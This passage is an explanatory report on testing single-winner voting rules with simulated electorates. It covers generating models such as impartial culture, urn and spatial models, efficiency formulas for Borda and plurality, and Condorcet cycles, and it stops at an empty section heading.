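# Testing voting rules on simulated electorates

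## How a simulated election works

A single-winner voting rule is a method for choosing one winner from the voters' ballots. With two candidates, most rules reduce to a majority vote. With three or more, there are dozens of rules, and they can produce different winners for the same voters. Researchers compare the rules by simulating elections. A computer program creates an electorate, assigns each voter a *rating* of each candidate (a number for how much the voter likes that candidate), turns the ratings into ballots, and checks which rules elect the candidate whom the researcher has defined as best. The program repeats this for thousands of elections and scores each rule by how often it elects the best candidate.

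### Why lists of properties are not enough

The older way to compare rules is to list logical properties and check which rules have them. Felsenthal's *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (2010) checks 17 rules for 14 paradoxes, outcomes that at least some people would find surprising and undesirable. In one paradox, a candidate loses by gaining support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 17 voters, in which the two candidates with the most first choices go to a runoff. Six voters rank the candidates A > B > C, five rank them C > A > B, four B > C > A, and two B > A > C. A and B lead with six first choices each, C's five supporters move to A, and A wins 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A up to first place, B falls to four first choices and is eliminated. A then faces C, B's remaining supporters prefer C, and C wins 9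 to 8.

Every rule fails at least one criterion on such a list. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with more than two candidates, any rule that does not let one fixed voter decide will sometimes reward people for voting insincerely. Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, any rule that elects the candidate who beats all the others head to head, whenever one exists, will sometimes give voters a better result if they stay at home. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which failures to accept, and a list does not show how much each failure matters. Experts working from nearly the same list have reached different conclusions. Felsenthal settled on the rules of Copeland and Kemeny (defined below). Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, argued from properties alone for a third rule, minimax, and gave reasons for ignoring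 all eight criteria it violates.

The lists don't show how often a failure happens or how much harm it does. Darlington remarks that the literature almost never addresses how likely an anomaly is in real data. The 17-voter example above proves that gaining support can hurt a candidate in a runoff, but it doesn't show how often this happens. A simulation can estimate that frequency. Plassmann and Tideman (2014), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, estimated the frequency of nine paradoxes, and of ties, under 14 rules. Most of these problems occurred less often under Black's and Nanson's rules than under the others, especially in elections with few voters.

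The harm to voters from a poor result is harder to measure, because it depends on how much they like the candidates. Nobody can observe that in a real election, and voters may have a motive to misreport it. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, avoid this problem by simulating elections, where "we know the utilities because we have generated them ourselves" (this report calls utilities "ratings"). They reason that a rule which more often finds the candidate with the highest total rating among artificial voters will also do so among real ones. They caution that the scores depend on the process that generated the voters, and that strategic voting may change them in practice. Both caveats are serious, and much of the work in this field is aimed at one or the other.

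### The steps

*In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier, 2010) divides what a researcher must specify into the environment and the decision process. The environment includes the number of voters, the number of candidates, and what the voters think of the candidates. The decision process combines the formal voting rule with an assumption about how people fill in their ballots.

1. It draws a rating of every candidate by every voter. The random process that produces the voters, the candidates and the ratings is the *generating model*; Laslier and others call it a "culture".
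2. It turns each voter's ratings into whatever ballot a rule needs, which may be a single name, a ranking, a set of approved names or a set of scores. The voter may be sincere or strategic.
3. It applies every rule to ballots from the same electorate.
4. It names the best candidate, by a definition that the researcher fixed beforehand.
5. It records, for each rule, whether the winner was that candidate, or how far the winner fell short.
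6. It draws a new electorate and starts again.

Because all the rules are tested on the same electorates, none can gain an advantage by being given easier elections. The program usually uses the ratings both to make the ballots and to judge the result, while the rule itself uses only the ballots. A rule's score therefore depends on how much of the relevant information the ballots and the count preserve. Some designs settle the result in advance. If voters copy their true ratings onto their ballots, the rule adds up those ratings, and the researcher defines the best candidate as the one with the highest total, the rule will score 100% whatever the generating model produces. Green-Armytage and colleagues report this perfect score for range voting under sincere ballots, and add that they expect strategic voting to undermine it.

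### Nine voters and three winners

A small election shows the rules at work. Nine voters rate three candidates from 0 to 10.

| Number of voters | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 0 | A > B > C |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 | C > B > A |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 | B > C > A |
| Total rating | 44 | 41 | 40 | |

*Plurality* elects the candidate with the most first choices. A has four, C three and B two, so A wins.

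A *runoff* sends the two candidates with the most first choices, here A and C, to a second round. The two voters who liked B best prefer C to A, so C wins 5 to 4. Felsenthal describes the usual runoff as having a threshold, usually at least 40% of the vote, at which the leader wins without a second round. A has 44%, so A wins outright if the threshold is 40% but loses to C in the second round if it is 50%. Simulations normally use the plain version with a second round between the top two.

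*Hare*, also known as instant runoff, the alternative vote or ranked-choice voting, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers those ballots to the next candidate on each, and repeats until someone has a majority. Here B is eliminated first and C wins, again 5 to 4. Hare and the plain runoff pick the same winner when there are three candidates, apart from ties, but they can pick different winners when there are more, because Hare eliminates candidates one at a time.

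*Coombs* works like Hare but eliminates the candidate with the most last-place votes. Five voters rank A last, so A is eliminated, and B then beats C 6 to 3. Some versions stop as soon as one candidate has a majority of first choices. Green-Armytage and colleagues omit this rule, which changes some winners, so researchers studying Coombs need to state which version they used.

The *Borda* count, which Jean-Charles de Borda presented to the French Royal Academy of Sciences in 1770, gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below them on each ballot. B gets 11 points, and A and C get 8 each. B wins even though only two voters rank B first, because nobody ranks B last.

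Three more rules use ballots other than rankings. In *range* voting, voters score each candidate, and the one with the highest total or, equivalently, the highest mean wins. If voters give their true ratings, A wins with a total of 44. In *majority judgment*, voters grade each candidate on a short verbal scale, such as "excellent" to "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins, with a further procedure for ties. If the ratings are used as grades, each candidate's median is the fifth of the nine numbers in order, which is 2 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C. C therefore wins, although its total is the lowest of the three.

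*Approval* voting lets each voter approve as many candidates as they like and elects the one with the most approvals. The ratings alone do not determine where a voter stops approving, so the same ratings can elect any of the three candidates here. Green-Armytage and colleagues assume that voters approve every candidate they rate at or above the average of their own ratings. Then all nine voters approve only their favourite, and A wins with four approvals. If the two voters in the third row also approve C, whom they rate 5, C wins with five. If everybody approves two candidates, B wins with nine.

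### Condorcet winners and cycles

The remaining rules start by using the rankings to decide a majority contest between each pair of candidates. In the nine-voter election, B beats A 5 to 4, B beats C 6 to 3, and C beats A 5 to 4. A loses to both rivals despite having the most first choices and the highest total rating. A candidate who beats every other candidate in these contests is the *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so every such rule elects B here.

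There may be no Condorcet winner. If one voter ranks the candidates A > B > C, another B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is a *cycle*, and from here on the word also serves as shorthand for any election without a Condorcet winner. Condorcet-consistent rules differ from one another only in what they do then:

- *Minimax* elects the candidate whose worst two-way defeat is the smallest.
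- *Copeland* elects the candidate who wins the most two-way contests, with half a point for a tie.
- *Black* elects the Borda winner.
- *Condorcet-Hare* elects the Hare winner.
- *Nanson* drops every candidate whose Borda score is below the average (in some versions, at or below it), recomputes the scores without them, and carries on until one is left. It never looks for a Condorcet winner directly, but a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score and so always survives.
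- *Kemeny* considers every possible ranking of the candidates, counts how many of the voters' two-way preferences agree with each, and elects the candidate at the top of the ranking with the most agreement.
- *Schulze* compares chains of defeats. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a chain from A to C, as strong as the weaker of the two defeats. The winner is a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

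In an electorate of eleven voters, five rank the candidates A > B > C, four rank them C > A > B and two rank them B > C > A. A beats B 9 to 2, B beats C 7 to 4, and C beats A 6 to 5. Minimax elects A, whose only defeat is by a single vote. The Borda scores are 14 for A, 10 for C and 9 for B, so Black also elects A, and so does Nanson, since B and C both fall below the average of 11. Hare eliminates B, whose two supporters go to C, and Condorcet-Hare therefore elects C, 6 to 5. Copeland gives a three-way tie because each candidate wins one pairwise contest. Kemeny and Schulze elect A because, as Green-Armytage and colleagues point out, both rules are equivalent to minimax when there are three candidates.

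All seven of these rules will therefore score nearly the same, whatever their merits, if the generating model hardly ever produces cycles. If a study finds no difference between minimax and Condorcet-Hare, the first thing to check is how many of its elections had a cycle.

### Which of the three winners is right?

A, B and C could each be considered the right winner, because A has the highest total rating, B wins every two-way contest, and C has the highest median rating. Plurality elects A, so it is right only by the first standard, and Hare elects C, so it is right only by the third. The ballots and ratings don't determine which standard to use, so the researcher has to choose one before the program can count how often each rule elects the right winner.

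Appeals to majority rule do not settle the argument, as one of Condorcet's examples shows. Of 81 voters, 30 rank the candidates A > B > C, 1 A > C > B, 29 B > A > C, 10 B > C > A, 10 C > A > B and 1 C > B > A. A beats B 41 to 40 and C 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner, yet B wins the Borda count, with 109 points to A's 101. Suppose a first place is worth *s*₁ points, a second place *s*₂ and a last place nothing. A then scores 31*s*₁ + 39*s*₂ and B scores 39*s*₁ + 31*s*₂, so A outscores B only if a second place is worth more than a first.

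This can be read as a defect of points systems, but the mathematician Donald Saari sees it as a reason not to always elect the Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his argument the most persuasive one against doing so. He first removes thirty voters who divide equally among A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, because their rankings form a balanced cycle that favours nobody. He then removes three more who form a balanced cycle in the opposite direction. Of the remaining voters, 20 rank A > B > C and 28 rank B > A > C, so B is plainly ahead. Balinski and Laraki proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule can always respect this kind of cancelling, so anyone who finds it compelling has to give up Condorcet consistency. Judging voting rules by how often they elect the Condorcet winner in a simulation therefore assumes from the start that Saari is wrong.

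### Where the method came from

Early studies differed in what they measured. David Klahr published a computer simulation of Condorcet's paradox in 1966, and William Ludwin's *Voting Methods* (1976) used pseudo-random data to compare plurality, runoff and exhaustive voting with the choices of Condorcet and Borda. Two works from 1978 set the pattern for most later studies. In *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory* (1978), Chamberlin and Cohen placed voters and candidates in a space of issues and measured how often four rules picked the Condorcet winner. In *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978), Weber drew every rating independently at random and measured "effectiveness", a rule's tendency to elect a candidate representative of the voters' preferences. In *A Pragmatic Method for Evaluating Election Schemes through Simulation* (1983), Bordley compared six rules and let voters' ratings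 be correlated, so that some voters resembled others. In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (1984), Merrill combined the two 1978 approaches, testing seven rules on both Weber's kind of random electorate and a spatial one, and scoring each rule on how often it elected the Condorcet winner and on the winner's average rating.

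## Drawing every rating independently

The simplest generating model draws every rating independently. For each voter and each candidate, the program picks a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An election with 99 voters and five candidates takes 495 draws. Because no draw affects another, a voter's rating of one candidate doesn't help predict their rating of the next, no candidate is generally better than the rest, and no two voters share a party or a set of interests. Weber built the 1978 comparison of rules on this model, which is simple enough to yield exact formulas.

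### The rankings it produces

Each candidate's rating is drawn independently from the same distribution, so swapping two candidates' names changes nothing, and every ranking is equally likely. Ties have probability zero, so *m* candidates can be ranked in *m*! ways (*m* × (*m* − 1) × … × 1), each with probability 1/*m*!. With three candidates, that is six rankings with probability 1/6 each. Voters' rankings are also independent of one another. A model with these properties is called an *impartial culture*. Rolland, Aubin and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation*, trace it to Guilbaud's 1952 work and think it is the oldest and most widely used model in voting simulations.

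The draws need not be uniform. Green-Armytage and colleagues draw ratings from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and still get impartial culture. The shape of the distribution has no effect on the rankings, but it changes how far apart a voter's ratings of their first, second and third choices tend to be, and those gaps determine which rule does best.

Rolland and colleagues wanted data for rules such as range voting and majority judgment, which need more than a ranking. Their uniform version is the same as Weber's. In their *Dirichlet* version, every voter rates their favourite candidate 1 and their least-liked 0. The program splits the interval from 0 to 1 into random gaps, adds the gaps up one at a time to get the ratings, and assigns these to the candidates in random order. The printed formula uses as many gaps as candidates, which leaves the bottom candidate above 0; using one gap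 fewer gives the intended scale. Drawing uniform ratings and stretching each voter's to run from 0 to 1 has the same effect. With five candidates, each gets a 1 from about 20% of voters and a 0 from another 20%. A voter's ratings are no longer independent, since only one candidate can be on top, but the candidates remain interchangeable and the rankings still follow impartial culture.

Their *copula* version lets a voter's ratings of different candidates rise and fall together. A copula is a joint distribution in which each variable, taken alone, is uniform between 0 and 1. Rolland and colleagues use the Gaussian copula. Their program draws a set of correlated normal variables for each voter and converts each one to its percentile. If all pairs of candidates have the same positive correlation, some voters are generous and others harsh, but the rankings still follow impartial culture. If A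 and B are more closely correlated with each other than with C, voters rank C between them less often, so the rankings no longer follow impartial culture.

### Voters who resemble one another

Rolland and colleagues offer the copula as a counterpart to *impartial anonymous culture*, a model from the 1970s in which voters are not independent of each other. But the copula they define links one voter's ratings of several candidates and leaves the voters independent, so the two models drop different independence assumptions.

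Impartial anonymous culture makes every division of the voters among the rankings equally likely. With two voters and two candidates, A and B, the voters can both prefer A, both prefer B, or split. Each outcome has probability 1/3 under impartial anonymous culture, while under impartial culture a split has probability 1/2 and the other two outcomes have probability 1/4 each. With 99 voters, impartial culture nearly always gives A between 40 and 60 votes, whereas impartial anonymous culture makes a 90–9 result as likely as a 50–49 one.

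Green-Armytage and colleagues generate these electorates with an urn. For three candidates, the urn starts with six balls, one for each ranking. The program draws a ball, gives the first voter that ranking, and puts the ball back with another for the same ranking. The second voter then has a 2/7 chance of sharing the first voter's ranking and a 1/7 chance of each of the others. After *t* voters, *c* of whom hold a given ranking, the next voter gets that ranking with probability (*c* + 1)/(*t* + 6). Rankings drawn early become more likely to be drawn again, so most electorates end up leaning towards a few rankings.

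The urn's tendency to repeat earlier rankings weakens as the number of candidates grows. With six candidates, the urn starts with 720 balls, and 99 voters add too few to change the odds much. The result is close to impartial culture unless the program adds more than one ball after each draw.

The urn produces only rankings, so Green-Armytage and colleagues add ratings by drawing three numbers per voter from a normal distribution. They give the largest to the voter's first choice, the next to the second and the smallest to the third. Voters then resemble one another in their rankings but not in how strongly they feel. On average, a voter who ranks A first likes A no more when most other voters also rank A first than when none of them do.

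### Why Borda does well

A voter's *m* uniform ratings divide the interval from 0 to 1 into *m* + 1 gaps. By symmetry, every gap has the same expected length, 1/(*m* + 1), so the candidate the voter ranks *k*th from the bottom has an expected rating of *k*/(*m* + 1). With three candidates, the expected ratings are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

Borda gives that candidate *k* − 1 points. Both scales rise in equal steps, so one converts directly into the other. With *n* voters,

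Borda score = (*m* + 1) × expected total rating − *n*.

The Borda winner is therefore the candidate with the highest expected total, given the rankings. In the nine-voter election of the first section, A has four first places and five last places, for an expected total of 4 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 4.25. The same calculation gives 5 for B and 4.25 for C. On that election's scale of 0 to 10, these become 42.5, 50 and 42.5, but the true totals were 44, 41 and 40. Borda elects B instead of A, the best candidate, because the seven voters who ranked B second rated B only 3. An average second choice would get 5, and no rule that uses only rankings could have detected the difference.

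### How much of the possible gain each rule captures

*Social utility efficiency*, which Weber called effectiveness, puts a randomly chosen candidate at 0 and the candidate with the highest total rating at 1, and measures where a rule's winner falls on average. In a large electorate with independent ratings, any rule that gives fixed points for each place has

efficiency = *r* × √(*m*/(*m* − 1)),

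where *r* is the correlation between a voter's rating of a candidate and the points the voter gives that candidate. The derivation has three steps:

1. A candidate's total rating is the sum of *n* independent draws, each with variance 1/12, so it is close to normal with standard deviation √(*n*/12). The best candidate's expected lead over the average is √(*n*/12) × *M*, where *M* is the expected maximum of *m* independent standard normal variables (0.846 for three candidates).
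2. The points totals are close to normal too, but each voter hands out a fixed number of points, so one candidate's gain is the others' loss. This gives any two candidates' totals a correlation of −1/(*m* − 1) and widens the top scorer's expected lead by a factor of √(*m*/(*m* − 1)). The lead is √*n* × *M* × √(*m*/(*m* − 1)) × the standard deviation of one voter's points for a candidate.
3. A lead in points predicts a lead in ratings at the usual regression rate, *r* × (standard deviation of ratings)/(standard deviation of points). Multiplying the lead in step 2 by this rate and dividing by the lead in step 1 cancels everything except *r* × √(*m*/(*m* − 1)).

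For Borda, the expected rating is linear in the place, so *r*² is the variance of *k*/(*m* + 1) divided by 1/12. The variance of *k* is (*m*² − 1)/12, which gives *r*² = (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) and an efficiency of √(*m*/(*m* + 1)).

For plurality, a candidate gets a voter's single point with probability 1/*m*. The candidate's expected rating is *m*/(*m* + 1) in that case and 1/2 overall, so the covariance between rating and points is (1/*m*) × (*m*/(*m* + 1) − 1/2) = (*m* − 1)/(2*m*(*m* + 1)). The points have standard deviation √(*m* − 1)/*m* and the ratings 1/√12. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives *r* = √(3(*m* − 1))/(*m* + 1), and the efficiency is √(3*m*)/(*m* + 1).

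Both results match Weber's, which the GitHub user endolith transcribes in *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*. The transcription includes a table of efficiencies in per cent, from which these columns come:

| Candidates | Plurality | Vote for half the candidates | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.65 | 81.65 | 81.65 |
| 3 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 86.60 |
| 4 | 69.28 | 80.00 | 89.44 |
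| 5 | 64.55 | 79.06 | 91.29 |
| 6 | 60.61 | 81.32 | 92.58 |
| 10 | 49.79 | 82.99 | 95.35 |
| Limit | 0 | 86.60 | 100 |

Even with two candidates the score is only 81.65%, because a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel. Plurality gets worse with more candidates, since voters still name only their favorite from a longer list. Borda gets better, since a longer ranking measures a voter's ratings more finely. Weber concluded that with many candidates Borda is essentially as effective as any rule can be. With *m* candidates, Weber's formula gives the same efficiency whether each voter names exactly *k* of them or exactly *m* − *k*. Asking voters to name two of three candidates, which amounts to asking for the worst, therefore works as well as asking for the best.

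Ballots that give information missing from a ranking can beat Borda. With three candidates, approval voting has an efficiency of 87.5% if voters approve everyone they rate above their own average. Weber's table gives this figure for an equivalent ballot, on which each voter votes for or against one candidate. The number of candidates a voter approves shows whether they rate the middle one closer to their favorite or their least favorite, which a ranking does not show. The advantage is tiny and appears only with more than a handful of voters. In the exact totals that endolith copies from Weber, Borda leads with five voters, 2.9765 to 2.9726, and approval leads with ten, 5.6719 to 5.6706.

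### The theorem behind the result

Borda's success depends on the even spacing of the expected ratings. *On the Justice of Decision Rules* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2011) covers uneven spacing too. It assumes that every voter's rating of every candidate is drawn independently from a single distribution, which can have almost any shape. It proves that, among all rules that use only rankings, the one with the highest expected total rating is then a *scoring rule*, which gives a fixed number of points for each place. The points for each place should equal the expected rating of the candidate a voter ranks there. The theorem holds for two or more voters and three or more candidates.

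A candidate's expected total, given all the ballots, is the sum of the ratings expected from each voter. Each expected rating depends only on the candidate's place on that voter's ballot, because other people's ballots are irrelevant when voters are independent, and the candidate's identity is irrelevant when all ratings come from the same distribution. The expected total is therefore a points total, and the best available choice is the candidate with the most points.

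The best points can be far from Borda's. Suppose there are three candidates, with 1 point for first place and 0 for last, so that Borda gives 1/2 for second. If the density of ratings rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, so that voters like most candidates, a voter's expected ratings from lowest to highest are 16/35, 24/35 and 30/35. Second place should then be worth (24 − 16)/(30 − 16) = 4/7 of a point. A density that falls in a straight line gives 3/7, and an exponential distribution, with many low ratings and a few very high ones, gives 1/3.

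Apesteguia and colleagues prove that a falling density moves the best rule towards plurality, while a rising one moves it towards *anti-plurality*, which gives a point to every candidate except the one ranked last. With three candidates, any symmetric distribution makes second place worth exactly half a point, so the best rule is Borda. With five candidates and normal draws, the best rule gives about 0, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 and 1 points from last place to first, while Borda gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A researcher who picks a distribution for convenience therefore also determines which ranked rule has the highest expected total.

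The same formula for the points holds even if one voter's ratings of different candidates are correlated, as long as voters draw independently of one another and the distribution treats all candidates alike. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) gives the formula for this case and credits it to Boutilier and colleagues. The Dirichlet version meets these conditions, and its expected ratings are evenly spaced, so Borda is best there too.

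The argument also applies to the urn model of Green-Armytage and colleagues, although its voters are not independent. The program attaches each voter's ratings without using anyone else's ballot, so a candidate's expected rating again depends only on its place in that voter's ranking. Three standard normal draws, sorted from highest to lowest, have expected values of about 0.85, 0 and −0.85. These values are evenly spaced, like Borda's points, so this way of attaching ratings gives Borda the highest expected total of any ranked rule in that model, however similar the voters' rankings are.

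The theorem can fail when other people's ballots carry information about a voter's ratings. Green-Armytage and colleagues found such a failure in a model that places voters and candidates along a line, where every scoring rule they tried gave a lower average total than the Condorcet-consistent rules.

### Close results and many cycles

Green-Armytage and colleagues object that impartial culture gives all candidates nearly equal plurality votes in a large electorate, which is very unlike real elections. With three candidates, each candidate's share of first choices averages 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.47 percentage points for 10,000 voters and 0.05 points for a million. Under impartial anonymous culture, the standard deviation stays near 18 points however large the electorate, so the objection is much weaker for that model.

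The candidates' average ratings are also close together. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, a randomly chosen candidate has an average rating of 0.5000, the plurality winner 0.5018, the Borda winner 0.5021 and the best candidate 0.5024. The efficiencies of 75% for plurality and 87% for Borda are correct, but they are shares of a possible gain of 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. Armstrong and Mattei note that the expected results of all rules approach the same limit as the electorate grows, and that the ratio magnifies the differences that remain. An efficiency score from this model therefore doesn't show how much voters gain unless the study also reports the gap in average rating between the best candidate and a randomly chosen one.

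When every two-way contest is close to a tie, cycles are common. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) gives the rate for three candidates and a very large electorate as 8.8% under impartial culture and 6.25% (1/16) under impartial anonymous culture. The rate rises steeply with more candidates. In *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, Darlington (2016) drew random ratings for 75 voters and found cycles in 2,595 of 10,000 elections with five candidates and 8,082 with forty. The number of voters made little difference.

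Published rates are not always comparable, because studies count different things. Darlington counted elections without a Condorcet winner. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Finding the Fairest Voting System Using Likelihood Analysis*, counted every election in which the majority preferences failed to form a consistent ranking, even if the cycle involved only losing candidates. With six candidates, their rate settled at around 67%. They also counted ties as inconsistent. Under impartial culture with three candidates, their rate was 6.87% with five voters but 23.81% with ten, because an even number of voters can tie.

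A model with this many cycles is useful for comparing minimax with Condorcet-Hare, but it overstates how much the difference between them would matter in an electorate where cycles are rare.

### The model as an extreme case

People who use this model rarely claim that it is realistic. Rolland and colleagues consider uniform draws legitimate for someone who knows nothing about the voters, but they find the resulting ratings unrealistic and recommend a spatial model instead. Darlington uses random ratings to represent voters who are as careless and misinformed as possible.

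Tsetlin and colleagues proved that no model in a certain class produces more cycles than impartial culture when there are three candidates and the electorate grows without limit. The class includes every model in which each voter independently draws a ranking, possibly with ties, from a fixed set of probabilities. It excludes only models whose probabilities already contain a majority cycle, since a large sample would reproduce it.

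The first half of the proof shows that cycles disappear in large electorates unless all three two-way contests are exact ties in the underlying probabilities. If those probabilities give A any lead over B, a large enough sample will show A ahead. The second half shows that, among models in which all three contests are tied, the one with equal probabilities for the six rankings produces the most cycles. Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to more candidates and support this with symmetry arguments, but they consider it too difficult to prove rigorously.

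The theorem doesn't cover electorates of a fixed size, and in their counterexample a small electorate often produces a cycle. Voters rank A > B > C with probability 0.502, and C > A > B and B > C > A with probability 0.249 each. A beats B and B beats C by wide margins, but A leads C by only 0.502 to 0.498. Among 99 voters, C beats A about 48% of the time and creates a cycle, far above the rate under impartial culture. Among a million voters, this almost never happens.

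The theorem also means that a low cycle rate is weak evidence that a model resembles real voters. Jones and colleagues let simulated voters be indifferent between candidates and saw the cycle rate for three candidates and 1,000,001 voters fall from 0.088 to 0.056. They took this as a sign that their more realistic voters explained why real cycles are rare. Tsetlin and colleagues reply that any departure from impartial culture, realistic or not, lowers the rate in very large electorates, except in models with a cycle built in.

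Cycle rates under impartial culture are best read as an upper limit for large three-candidate elections. No matching theorem exists for efficiency, and the proof does not show that impartial culture is the hardest test for plurality or Borda. The model is neutral between candidates, but with uniform ratings it favours Borda over every other rule that uses rankings.

The model is still worth running first, because a program can be checked against its exact answers. With three candidates, two voters and random tie-breaking, the winner's total rating should average 1.2500 under plurality and 1.2917 under Borda. With 30 voters, Weber's figures are 16.0190 and 16.1597. If a program's averages don't converge to these values over many elections, there is an error in how it draws ratings, fills in ballots or counts votes.

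## Building ratings from positions, quality and error

Independent ratings leave out two patterns: voters who like one left-wing candidate tend to like others, and some candidates are better than the rest. Darlington builds in both patterns by adding up four parts:

*r* = *f*(*d*) + *q* + *g* + *e*

*r* is one voter's rating of one candidate, *d* is the distance between them on the issues, and *f* is a function that falls as the distance grows. The quality term *q* is the same for every voter. The group term *g* depends on which groups the voter and the candidate belong to. The error *e* is a fresh random draw for every pair of voter and candidate. If *f*, *q* and *g* are all zero, the ratings are independent again.

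Most studies leave some parts out. Darlington's simulations never use *g*, and ten of the eleven studies in the 2016 paper omit *q*.

### Distance

A model that uses only the distance part is a *spatial model*. Each issue is an axis, each candidate is a point, and each voter is a point at the policies they like best. Voters prefer nearer candidates. This doesn't assume that voters are selfish, because a rich person who wants high taxes on the rich has a position like anyone else.

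With a single axis and an odd number of voters, the candidate nearest the median voter is always the Condorcet winner. Suppose A stands to the left of B and is nearer the median. The median voter is then to the left of the midpoint between A and B, and so is everyone further left. These voters are a majority, and they all prefer A. Laslier uses this model as an easy way to generate elections that have a Condorcet winner. Since all Condorcet-consistent rules elect that winner, the model can't be used to compare them with each other.

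### Quality

Darlington's quality term covers traits such as honesty, intelligence, experience and charm. Voters may weigh these traits differently, so the average weights determine a candidate's quality, and individual departures from them go into the error term. A program can draw one number per candidate from a normal distribution and add it to every voter's rating of that candidate.

A strong quality term can make voters unanimous. Suppose ratings fall by one point per unit of distance. A voter's distances to A and B can't differ by more than the distance between A and B, so if A's lead in quality is larger than that, every voter prefers A. This result depends on ratings falling linearly with distance. If they fall with the square of distance, A's lead only moves the dividing line towards B, and voters far enough out on B's side still prefer B.

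Even a moderate quality term can make the rules agree in a large electorate, because the voters' separate tastes average out. A model from Rolland and colleagues has a quality term but no positions. It gives each candidate a mean, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and draws each voter's rating from a normal distribution around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.25. With five candidates, the two highest means are 1/6 apart on average. At that gap, about 68% of voters prefer the best candidate to the runner-up. With 10,000 voters, this share varies by chance by only about half a percentage point. The best candidate almost always has the most first choices, the highest total and a majority over every rival, so plurality, Borda, minimax and range voting all elect that candidate.

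This model can produce ties, which the program must break before it can fill in rankings. Rolland and colleagues set ratings below 0 to 0 and ratings above 1 to 1, so a candidate with a mean of 0.9 gets exactly 1 from 34% of voters. If a second candidate has a mean of 0.95, 14% of voters give both candidates a 1.

The *beta* version also varies the shape of each candidate's ratings. Some candidates get mostly middling ratings, while others get many near 0 and many near 1. The rules can then disagree however large the electorate is. Suppose 40% of voters rate A at 1 and the rest rate A at 0, while everyone rates B and C near 0.5. A gets 40% of first choices, and B and C share the other 60%, so A can win under plurality. Yet A has the lowest average rating and would lose to either B or C in a two-way contest, 60% to 40%.

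Laslier treats quality as a true ranking that voters try to discover. Each voter compares the candidates in pairs and sometimes makes a mistake. With the settings Laslier uses most, a voter is right 60% of the time about neighbours in the true ranking, and 87% of the time about the best and worst of five candidates. When there are many voters, all the rules tested select the best candidate with high probability. Small electorates do worse. With five voters, the truly best candidate was the Condorcet winner in 52% of elections, and a worse candidate was the Condorcet winner in another 22%. With 11 voters, the figures were 69% and 18%.

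Darlington left quality out partly because evidence from real elections favours spatial models, and partly because unpublished trials showed that a quality term makes cycles rarer, which leaves fewer elections for comparing Condorcet-consistent rules. Darlington also argues that parties, petitions and endorsements screen out weak candidates, so those who reach the ballot differ more in policy than in quality. This is plausible, but Darlington offers no measurements of it. Leaving quality out also affects the results, since Borda beat minimax in the one study that included it.

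### Group membership

For the group term, Darlington uses a square table that gives each group's average attitude to candidates from each group. The groups might be based on religion, ethnicity or neighbourhood.

Such a table can produce cycles that don't fade as the electorate grows. Suppose three equal groups have one candidate each, and voters rate their own candidate 10. Group 1 rates candidate 2 at 5 and candidate 3 at 0. Group 2 rates candidate 3 at 5 and candidate 1 at 0. Group 3 rates candidate 1 at 5 and candidate 2 at 0. Candidate 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with two thirds of the vote. Darlington calls examples like this contrived and guesses that they are rare in practice.

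Laslier's *distributive* models suggest that group conflict could matter more. Each candidate offers to divide a fixed sum unequally among the voters, who each care only about their own share. Laslier proposes interpreting the voters as social groups of equal size, since a candidate can aim promises at groups but not at individuals. The table shows how often there was a Condorcet winner in Laslier's simulations with 11 voters.

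| Model | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two dimensions, uniform | 98.9% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Impartial culture | 92.0% | 74.6% | 44.5% |
| Unequal division of a fixed sum | 82.5% | 50.0% | 2.9% |

### Error

Darlington's error term combines misperception, which may come from a voter's inattention or a candidate's deceit, with any real tie between one voter and one candidate. For example, a voter may favour a next-door neighbour because the voter would like easy access to an elected official. A program should keep misperception and real ties separate.

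The neighbour's preference is genuine, so it belongs in the total that defines the best candidate. A misperception should affect the ballot but not that total. A program that uses the same ratings for the ballots and the total counts every mistake as a true preference.

### A cycle from three voters

In two dimensions, distance alone can produce a cycle. Darlington gives an example with candidates A at (1, 4), B at (5, 5) and C at (6, 1), and voters R at (2, 2), S at (3, 6) and T at (7, 3). R is one unit from A on the first axis and two on the second, so the distance is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. The others follow in the same way:

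| Voter | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2.24 | 4.24 | 4.12 | A > C > B |
| S | 2.83 | 2.24 | 5.83 | B > A > C |
| T | 6.08 | 2.83 | 2.24 | C > B > A |
| Total | 11.15 | 9.31 | 12.19 | |

B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each by two votes to one. Each candidate also has one first place, one second and one last, so the rankings provide no basis for choosing among them. But if ratings fall linearly with distance, B has the highest total.

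### Why large symmetric electorates have no cycles

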